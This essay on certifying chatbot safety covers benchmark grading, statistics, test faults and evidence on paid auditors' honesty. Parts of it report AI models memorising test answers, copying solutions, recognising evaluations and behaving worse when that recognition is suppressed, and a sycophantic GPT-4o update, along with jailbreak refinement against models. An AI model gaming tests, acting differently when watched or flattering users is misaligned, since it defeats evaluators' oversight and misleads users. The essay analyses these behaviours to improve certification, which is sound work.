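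AILuminate uses a panel of language models to grade 12,000 replies, because human graders would be slow and somewhat inconsistent. MLCommons trained some of these models on human-labelled replies, using the majority label from three raters for each reply. It does not disclose which models are in the panel or how it combines their judgements. A company with a copy of the panel could use it to filter its chatbot's replies and get a perfect score even if the chatbot were not perfectly safe.

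The share of violating replies then determines the grade, both overall and for each hazard:

| Grade | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring systems among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and using the worse of their two scores. This guarantees that at least two widely available systems earn a Good. Four of the five grades therefore compare a product with its competitors and don't measure how much harm either does. As the reference improves, an unchanged chatbot can drop from Good to Fair. This is a sensible way to encourage an industry to improve but an awkward basis for a legal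 requirement, since a company could break the law because another company released a safer model.

MLCommons designed the grading panel to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags acceptable replies. This is the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues have observed, and a product's error band can span several grades. They point out that the same bias applies to the reference system, which reduces the effect on grades.

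Some distortion remains, though. Suppose the panel misses 20 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable replies, and the reference system has a true violation rate of 1 percent. The panel will report 1.8 percent for the reference. It will report nearly 1.2 percent for a chatbot with a true rate of 0.2 percent, which will get a Good when it deserves a Very Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 4 percent will score 4.2 percent, or 2.3 times the reference, and get a Fair instead of a Poor. The errors move ratings towards the middle. No chatbot could earn an Excellent, because even a perfect one would appear to violate 1 percent of the time.

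A certifier could fix much of this by having people read every flagged reply. With these error rates, the panel would flag about 140 of a careful chatbot's 12,000 replies, which people could read in a few days at most. They would also have to read a random sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many violations the panel missed.

In mid-2026 MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with public results for English and French. MLCommons (2025) had added French in a release numbered 1.1. A separate benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, is a draft numbered 0.5, and its report does not name the models tested. MLCommons is also developing a standard for the reliability of AI agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

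The jailbreak results show that a model's grade for ordinary use is a poor guide to how it will withstand determined attackers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. Even testing with a fixed list of jailbreaks may overstate a product's safety. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval refined its prompts against the model under test, and their effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps.

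### Whether the score measures the behaviour

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the property it claims to measure. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems as the task and an exact match with the right answer as the metric. Either choice could make the score misleading. A model might have memorised the problems, or it might reason well but write the answer in an unexpected format.

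For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

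These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Alignment benchmarks made up only 8 percent of the sample, and none of the papers was meant to support a legal requirement. A certifier with money and a narrow purpose could do better, but it would probably start from published benchmarks and hire the people who build them, so the field's usual practices still matter.

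Psychologists have used a statistical method to check validity since the 1950s, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI. Tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). In the simplest model, product *i* gets the score *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ on test *j*, where *θ*ᵢ is the product's hidden level of the property, *λ*ⱼ is how strongly the test reflects it, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is error.

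A standards body could give 30 companion chatbots three different suicide-safety tests and one test of how readily they refuse harmless requests. If the suicide-safety tests rank the chatbots similarly and the refusal test ranks them differently, the safety tests are probably measuring the same real property. If all four rankings match, the safety tests may only be measuring how readily chatbots refuse. A chatbot that ends every difficult conversation would then score well despite leaving suicidal users without support.

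Testers can also easily make the mistake of measuring what a model knows when the certificate concerns what it does. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, in partnership with the government's CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Across roughly 30 leading models, even those that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A high score for recognising danger would therefore have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

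Official guidance has so far concentrated on capabilities. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary. In July, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union went further through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. Under the guide, evaluators should define the property before testing it, justify their choice of tasks, and check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

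All of this would improve a certifier's work, but the guide excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. A certificate of behavioural safety is a claim about that likelihood. The guide also excludes tests of safeguards (including automated refusal tests), tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. The network may cover some of these topics later. For now, the guide does not contain an agreed international method for testing a chatbot's behaviour that a legislature could cite.

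### When the test itself is wrong

Even a widely trusted test can contain many faulty questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a real bug in open-source software, and automated checks then test the fix. Such fixes should be much easier to grade than a conversation about suicide. To build the test, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500.

In February 2026, a year and a half after releasing the test, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems. It had chosen problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 percent of the audited problems. In 35.5 percent, the checks demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One set of checks looked for a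 function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the checks covered features that the description had left out.

OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4 percent fault rate does not apply to the whole test. But the faulty problems, about 82 of them, make up 16 percent of the test's 500. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. If a law had set the pass mark at 85 percent, the easiest way for a model to pass would have been to have seen the answers in advance.

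OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models over as many as 15 turns to find out what they had memorised of the coding test. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original bug fix or specific wording from the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter that the checks required but the problem description didn't mention.

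OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited that test too. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that roughly 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in how they are measured, but the independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found similar problems, judging 15 to 24 percent of the cases unsolvable.

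Broken tasks can also help a bad product pass. The best models scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, so if 30 percent of the tasks were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete fix would pass. Models may have passed others by guessing or from memory.

These audits concern coding ability, and nobody has published a comparable audit of a major behavioural test. There is little reason to expect a behavioural test to do better, because people write its scenarios and grading rules, and a reply can't be checked by running it, as code can. A certification standard therefore needs a budget for auditing its test items, a way for developers to challenge them, and a procedure for regrading products when an item turns out to be wrong.

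### Whether two laboratories would agree

A standards body can measure how much a score depends on who did the testing by sending one fixed version of a chatbot to ten laboratories, giving them all the same written standard, and comparing their results. Makers of physical standards routinely run trials like this, and a certificate for AI behaviour needs one before anyone attaches a legal penalty to it.

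Laboratories can differ in many small ways, such as how they word the instructions, how many attempts they allow, and which version of the grading model they use. They may also choose different temperatures, a setting that controls how much a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that the grading criteria and graders should always be the same when evaluators compare models, but it allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A certificate covers the product as customers get it, so the standard should fix the prompts and settings as well.

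The government institutes are well placed to run the trial and have made a start. NIST reports that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have conducted a joint exercise. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), members of the international network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of shared practices and open questions two months later. Agreement on practices should make results more alike, but it doesn't show how alike they are, and a court would want that figure before it upheld a penalty over a narrow failure.

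The evidence from related work is not encouraging. Human reviewers and supervised AI agents disagreed about at least 49 of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, even though both could read the code. Judging whether a chatbot was "supportive" leaves more room for disagreement.

Some inconsistency in test results comes from the product. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows how to separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on both a simple table task and a logical fallacy task. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the fallacy task, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

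Two chatbots can have the same average rate of harmful replies but fail in different ways. One might give a harmful reply to the same 1 percent of prompts every time, while another might give a harmful reply to any prompt 1 percent of the time. The developer of the first can find the bad prompts and fix them, and a second laboratory that uses the same prompts will see the same failures. With the second chatbot, each laboratory will see different failures, and a prompt that passes one test may fail the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to consider the Princeton researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents. A certificate should report reliability in this sense separately from the average failure rate.

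### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a certifier runs 3,000 independent test conversations and sees no failures. By the formula used earlier for 718 conversations, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time if the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, so the certifier can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent would still produce 10,000 failures in ten million conversations. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 fails, the certifier needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and for one in a million, it needs about three million.

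Average scores also have a margin of error. If a product scores 90 percent on 1,000 independent items, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about two percentage points either way. A competing product that scores 88 percent on a separate sample of 1,000 may be just as good, because the margin on the difference between them is almost three points.

Both calculations assume that the items are independent, but test designers often produce items by rewording a smaller number of originals. Suppose the 3,000 conversations are 300 scenarios, each in ten versions, and the chatbot always passes or fails all ten versions of a scenario. The certifier then has 300 independent results and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, which allows up to about 100,000 failures in ten million conversations.

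Real test items will usually fall somewhere in between. If the 1,000 scored items are 100 originals in ten versions each, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be for independent items. The margin of error grows from about two points to more than four. MLCommons' register of ways a benchmark can fail includes this kind of padding, and it suggests reporting the number of original prompts and templates, which a legal standard should require.

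The margin of error also depends on what the certifier wants to claim. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the specific questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have given a different score. A certifier who asked the same 300 questions a hundred times each would know a product's accuracy on those questions almost exactly, but would know much less about its accuracy on the other questions users might ask. A certificate for ordinary use has to cover those other questions too, so it needs the larger margin.

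A pass mark of zero failures looks strict, but it makes a poor rule. Take a good chatbot that fails only once in 10,000 conversations. In a test of 3,000, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. The certifier can keep the same protection for the public, a 5 percent chance of passing a product that fails 0.1 percent of the time, by running more conversations and tolerating a failure or two:

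| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that the good chatbot fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 26 percent |
| 1 | About 4,750 | 8 percent |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 3 percent |

The difference is even larger when a second laboratory repeats the test on fresh conversations. Two laboratories that make no errors would disagree about the good chatbot 38 percent of the time if the test allows no failures, and about 5 percent of the time if it allows two. Automated conversations cost little to run, so there is little reason to use the smaller test.

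Regulators cannot determine an acceptable failure rate from statistics alone. MLCommons set AILuminate's 0.1 percent ceiling for an Excellent grade as a goal to encourage progress, and described it as beyond what systems achieved at the time. China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots before public release, but regulators still need to justify the numbers they choose. They could compare the chatbot with the help a user would otherwise get, for instance by giving the same scenarios to trained crisis-line volunteers. Alternatively, they could take the number of harmful replies they are willing to tolerate in a year and divide it by the number of conversations. A popular chatbot would then need a lower failure rate than one with few users.

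Scores in small categories need particular care. AILuminate's suicide and self-harm test has 1,000 prompts, so a chatbot could give one violating reply and still earn an Excellent in that category. With one failure in 1,000, the true failure rate could be nearly 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, even before allowing for similar prompts or grading errors.

### Gaming, secrecy and models that recognise a test

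The simplest defence against memorised answers is to keep the questions secret. Scale kept the DualChem questions private. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation does the same to keep test data out of training. The programme's first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test how a chatbot treats its users.

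Each use of a secret test can expose its prompts. When a certifier tests a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, it has to send the prompts to those servers, where the developer could record them. MLCommons lists this as one of the ways its benchmark could fail, and it keeps prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official test. A certifier could also ask the developer to agree by contract not to keep the prompts, or run the model on a computer the certifier controls.

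Secret questions are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI and independent auditors found the faults in the SWE-bench tests because they could read the tests. A company that fails a secret compulsory test may never learn that a question was wrong. The best compromise is probably to let a second accredited laboratory audit the questions in use, and to publish each set after retiring it.

A product can take shortcuts even when the test questions are hidden. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A chatbot developer could similarly inflate its safety score by making the chatbot refuse every question that mentions a hazard on the published list. MLCommons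 forbids this and may exclude offenders. A better standard would also include harmless questions on the same topics and penalise needless refusals.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more troubling problem. Developers and outside evaluators reported in 2025 and 2026 that advanced models often recognise tests. Some models mentioned the test in the reasoning they wrote before answering. When researchers asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, the best ones did much better than chance. In some experiments, researchers weakened the internal signals that accompany this recognition, and the models then behaved worse, which suggests that their good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

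The size of the effect varied between models and scenarios. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily hiding anything, since many test scenarios are plainly artificial. But the sampling arithmetic assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way in test conversations as in real ones. If it doesn't, 30,000 clean conversations are no better evidence of how it behaves in real use than 3,000, because both samples only measure its behaviour under test. Some carmakers installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without any engineer intending it.

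Certifiers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts, writing scenarios from real conversations that users have agreed to share, and spreading the questions over weeks instead of sending thousands in an hour. They can also give the model the same request in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one, and compare the replies. A large difference would be a good reason to withhold the certificate, but a small one is weaker evidence in the model's favour, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

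### Updates that outrun the certificate

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, and could reinforce a user's anger or doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company later said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release included none specifically for sycophancy.

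A certificate issued in March 2025 would not have described the chatbot that people were using during those days. An annual audit would probably have missed the episode. Immediate retesting might have missed it too, if the standard covered only listed hazards such as weapons and hate. In that case, the certifier would have confirmed that the new version still refused to explain bomb-making and renewed its certificate, even though the chatbot had become worse for vulnerable users. Any rule for updates therefore has to specify which behaviours to retest as well as when to retest them.

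A developer that advertises an AILuminate result must offer the product with the same model weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested. If it adds a new system prompt, it must clearly present the product as untested. Results from a withdrawn version of the benchmark must be labelled obsolete. MLCommons can correct the record publicly, restrict the use of its trademarks or ban a developer permanently. However, it relies partly on developers' periodic declarations, so enforcement depends on noticing changes that developers haven't declared.

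Companies that change their products every week would find this rule hard to follow. For changes smaller than a new model but larger than a corrected spelling mistake, the certifier could run a short automated test, then run the full test if the results changed. The developer could release the new version to 1 percent of users while it waited for the results.

Frequent retesting gives a developer more chances to pass by luck, as does applying to several certifiers. Suppose a developer submits 20 trivially different versions of a chatbot that fails 0.1 percent of the time. If the certifier gives each version the zero-failure test with 3,000 fresh conversations, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The certifier can prevent this by combining the results from near-identical versions.

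### Monitoring and narrower claims

Checks on real conversations avoid several of these problems, because the users are real, the conversations can last for months, and the model has no test to recognise. Problems like those in the GPT-4o update should show up within days. The AILuminate designers thought users' privacy made it almost impossible to build their benchmark from real conversations. But a developer could run a certifier's software on its own servers and share only the totals and a small sample with the names removed.

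Monitoring is laborious because harmful replies are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 conversations about self-harm contains a reply that endorses suicide, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of these replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations. In a million such conversations, the classifier would catch 90 of the 100 harmful replies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers would have to read more than 100 conversations to find each real failure. A large company can afford this review. But monitoring finds a harmful reply only after somebody has received it, so it can supplement a test before release but cannot replace one for dangers where a single failure is catastrophic.

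Certifiers can also limit a certificate to a particular use of a product. In August 2026, NIST published a draft framework for organisations that want to build a test around their own use of an AI system. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital that deploys a chatbot to book appointments could test it thoroughly on the few hundred kinds of request it will receive, and those tests could support a certificate limited to that use. But if every company builds its own test, buyers can't compare the results, and a company may leave out the questions its product would fail. A standard could require a common set of tests and let each industry add its own.

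A defensible certificate for the companion chatbot might state that version 4.2, with a named system prompt and set of filters, gave two violating replies in 6,300 English test conversations about self-harm. It would also state that the conversations came from 2,000 original scenarios and that people had checked the automated grading. It would give the margin of error, allowing for the similar scenarios, and list what the test did not cover, which was voice, expert attackers and conversations longer than 20 messages. An insurer or a regulator could use that information, but a parent looking at an app store would see only the badge and would probably take it to mean that the chatbot is safe.

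## Experiments and statistics: whether paid certifiers report the truth

A sound test doesn't help if the certifier misreports the result. The models described earlier predict that certifiers will be lenient towards companies that choose and pay them, but measuring how lenient real certifiers are requires data. AI has too few certifiers to study yet, so the evidence comes from factory audits, car inspections, appliance labels, website seals and workplace safety. In the factory study, researchers randomly changed certifiers' incentives and measured the effect.

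### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit in three seasons of the year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably didn't take the measurements at all.

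Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes over two years:

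1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

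Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Auditors had put 73 percent between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a cluster that honest measurement error would not produce. The colleges found 19 percent in that range.

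Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. About 44 percent of the true readings exceeded the limit, so auditors were hiding roughly two violations in three. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, so its auditors still hid roughly one violation in seven.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the result does not depend on better auditors having signed up for the new system. This is encouraging for AI certification because it suggests that ordinary certifiers, and not only unusually principled ones, can become much more honest when they are rewarded for honesty.

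About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

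Only the dirtiest factories responded, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a factory was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit. If AI regulators also punished only the worst failures, the developer of a moderately unsafe chatbot would have little to fear from an honest report, so accurate certificates alone might do little to make the chatbot safer.

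The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, but two results suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks both helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump under the old system. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at factories under the old system, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too.

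Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them. Back-checks alone would be weak because auditors would still want a reputation for leniency to win future clients. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

The study lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Even so, Gujarat's regulator acted on the results, approving changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and issuing a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment. Duflo and colleagues put the costs at about $1,300 per factory and, tentatively, the benefits from cleaner air and water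 at $7,300.

### Competition among car inspectors

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, but passing a car may win a garage years of profitable repair work from the car's owner. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. An owner whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

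Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for the car's mileage, age, make and model, and the neighbourhood. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to a little over 1 percent fewer failures per extra competitor. Over the four years, at least 39,000 more cars would have failed if no station had had a competitor nearby.

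These figures cover only the leniency associated with nearby competitors, and cheating overall may be far more common. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of an older tailpipe test in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

Pass rates could be higher in areas with many stations because those areas differ in other ways, rather than because the stations compete. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at police departments, universities and utilities that test only their own vehicles and so have no customers to lose. These stations' pass rates were lower where there were more stations nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

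The best evidence of cheating comes from a change in the test. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the inspection, but this also resets several self-checks, which take a lot of driving to complete again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, but newer cars could have only one, which made the trick harder. An extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and hardly at all for the newer ones.

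Competition was still not randomly assigned, and Bennett and colleagues say their results are not definitive proof of cause and effect. But their several comparisons fit cheating better than most alternatives. They also fit the credit-rating model better than Lizzeri's, since a garage, like a rating agency, can quietly bias its results.

New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had good reason to fear failure, since 40 percent of them stopped testing within a year. In a young market for AI certificates, every certifier would be new and looking for clients. A few well-known laboratories might protect their reputations instead, but policymakers should not expect new competitors to make those laboratories stricter.

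Licensing did not eliminate the problem either. In 2010 officials made nearly 7,000 open and undercover visits, including at least one to every station. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Inspectors evidently still have many chances to do favours between yearly visits. A test that leaves the inspector less discretion seems to have worked better. This is a second reason, besides consistency between laboratories, for an AI standard to fix the prompts, settings and grading rules.

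### Fake products and Energy Star

The Energy Star label once relied mainly on manufacturers' own claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether anyone checked them. Its investigators created four fake manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox, and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist (*Energy Star Program*, 2010).

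Energy Star approved 15 of the 20. It rejected two and had not answered the other three applications when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and a computer monitor that got approval within 30 minutes. Two of the fake manufacturers received enquiries from real companies wanting to buy their products.

Most of these applications tested self-declaration, because Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. For two of those four, the programme insisted on a verifier it had chosen, and GAO judged that the control worked. For another, the investigators got around the requirement by stating that the product met a safety standard for ozone, a claim nobody verified. Two successes are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with the Gujarat result, where the factory also lost the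 right to choose its auditor.

Officials told GAO that they also relied on tests of products already on sale and on companies reporting their competitors. GAO did not evaluate those checks, so the investigation shows how easy it was to get the label but not how long a bad product would have kept it. Both matter for AI, because a chatbot could reach millions of users before a later check removed its certificate.

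Stricter checks can also drive companies away from a voluntary scheme. In a later report, GAO found that third-party certification testing had raised the cost of taking part in Energy Star, and that some manufacturers were considering scaling back their participation. A voluntary AI mark would involve the same trade-off between rigour and participation, unless customers or the law made it valuable enough to justify the cost.

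### Which companies apply

Even an honest certifier can issue a misleading seal if careless companies are more eager to apply than careful ones and the checks are too weak to stop them. For example, a dubious shop may need a seal much more than a famous shop that customers already trust. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman looked for this effect among more than 500,000 popular websites. He used safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor to compare sites that had a privacy seal from another company, TRUSTe, with sites that didn't.

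In SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4 percent of the TRUSTe-certified sites were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. In a 2009 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, he found the same pattern among complex commercial sites and blamed certifiers for issuing seals without substantial verification.

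TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Its standards covered privacy and informed choice about personal data, whereas SiteAdvisor rated sites for safety more generally, so a site could deserve both the seal and the bad rating. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took a "trust" seal as a promise about more than the privacy policy.

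TRUSTe's 12 percent rejection rate is only limited evidence of rigour, because the share of certified companies that are careless also depends on who applies. Suppose that 1,000 developers each make one companion chatbot, and 50 of them are careless. One in five careful developers applies for a certificate, but three in five careless ones do, since they have more to gain. The certifier gets 190 careful applicants and 30 careless ones. If it accepts all the careful ones and rejects half of the careless ones, 15 of the 205 certified developers are careless, or 7.3 percent, compared with 4.4 percent of the uncertified ones. The certifier would have to reject more than two-thirds of careless applicants for certified developers to be less likely to be careless than uncertified ones.

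Compulsory certification removes this problem, because both careful and careless developers must apply. In a voluntary scheme, a demanding test can also reverse the problem by discouraging companies that expect to fail from applying.

The evidence on workplace safety is more favourable to private certification. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel linked fewer injuries to certification under OHSAS 18001, a standard for how employers manage health and safety. Because employers chose whether to seek the certificate, it is hard to be sure how much certification reduced injuries and how much safer employers were more likely to apply, though either would make the certificate informative to a buyer.

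This partly answers the objection that management-system certificates only check paperwork. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because an AI company may never hear about a user its chatbot harmed. An employer sees its workers' injuries and pays for many of them through lost work and insurance, so good procedures have known problems to address.

The evidence for public inspections is stronger. California's workplace safety agency picks some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, with no sign that employers lost sales or cut jobs. The study shows that inspectors whom the inspected company neither chooses nor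 pays can reduce injuries, but not that they do better than private inspectors, because it compared inspection with no inspection.

### What can be re-measured in AI

The Gujarat reforms worked partly because someone else could measure the same chimney by the same method and compare the result with the auditor's. Some AI tests are at least as easy to repeat. If a certifier reports two harmful replies in 6,300 conversations, a second laboratory can test the same version of the chatbot with fresh conversations from the same pool. The developer can preserve that exact version, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. The regulator only has to allow for chance and for ordinary differences between laboratories before it accuses the certifier of lying.

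A judgement is harder to check. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a developer has adequately reduced the risk of its model helping someone to make a biological weapon. If a second evaluator disagrees, there is no agreed true value to show which of them is wrong, and a disaster that would settle the question may never happen. With enough cases, a regulator could still check whether a certifier is consistently more lenient than independent reviewers.

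Suppose an honest certifier disagrees with the reviewer on 20 percent of judgements, and a lenient one on 40 percent. If the regulator reviews five judgements and penalises any certifier with three or more disagreements, it will catch the lenient one only 32 percent of the time and wrongly penalise the honest one 6 percent of the time. If it reviews 50 judgements and penalises any certifier with 15 or more disagreements, it will catch the lenient one 95 percent of the time and still wrongly penalise the honest one 6 percent of the time. This assumes the judgements are independent. A certifier with dozens of chatbot clients could supply 50 judgements in a year, but one whose only clients are two frontier developers might struggle to.

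Paying certifiers to agree with a reviewer also carries a risk that hardly arose in Gujarat. A certifier may try to guess what the reviewer will think and leave out an unusual concern, which in frontier AI may be the valuable one. I would therefore tie pay to repeatable measurements and not to opinions, which reviewers should still read and criticise in public.

A regulator that has no true value to check certifiers' reports against can create one by planting a known fault. It could train an ordinary chatbot to endorse suicide plans in certain rare situations, then submit it for certification under an invented company's name. A certifier that passed the chatbot would have missed the fault. GAO's alarm clock was a crude version of this test. Duflo and colleagues point to a theoretical version by Rahman (2012), in which the authority randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports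 it.

Planted faults would work best for small products. No certifier would mistake an invented company for a frontier developer, so a real developer would have to cooperate by submitting an altered model. The method also tests certifiers only on faults that the regulator has thought of.

Random assignment would also need some adjustment for AI. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where starting with a new client is costly. A developer might reasonably object to an evaluator that works for a competitor or has poor security. But it should have to give a reason, because an unlimited right to refuse would let it reject evaluators until it got a lenient one.

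### Rules the studies support

The evidence favours these rules for an AI scheme:

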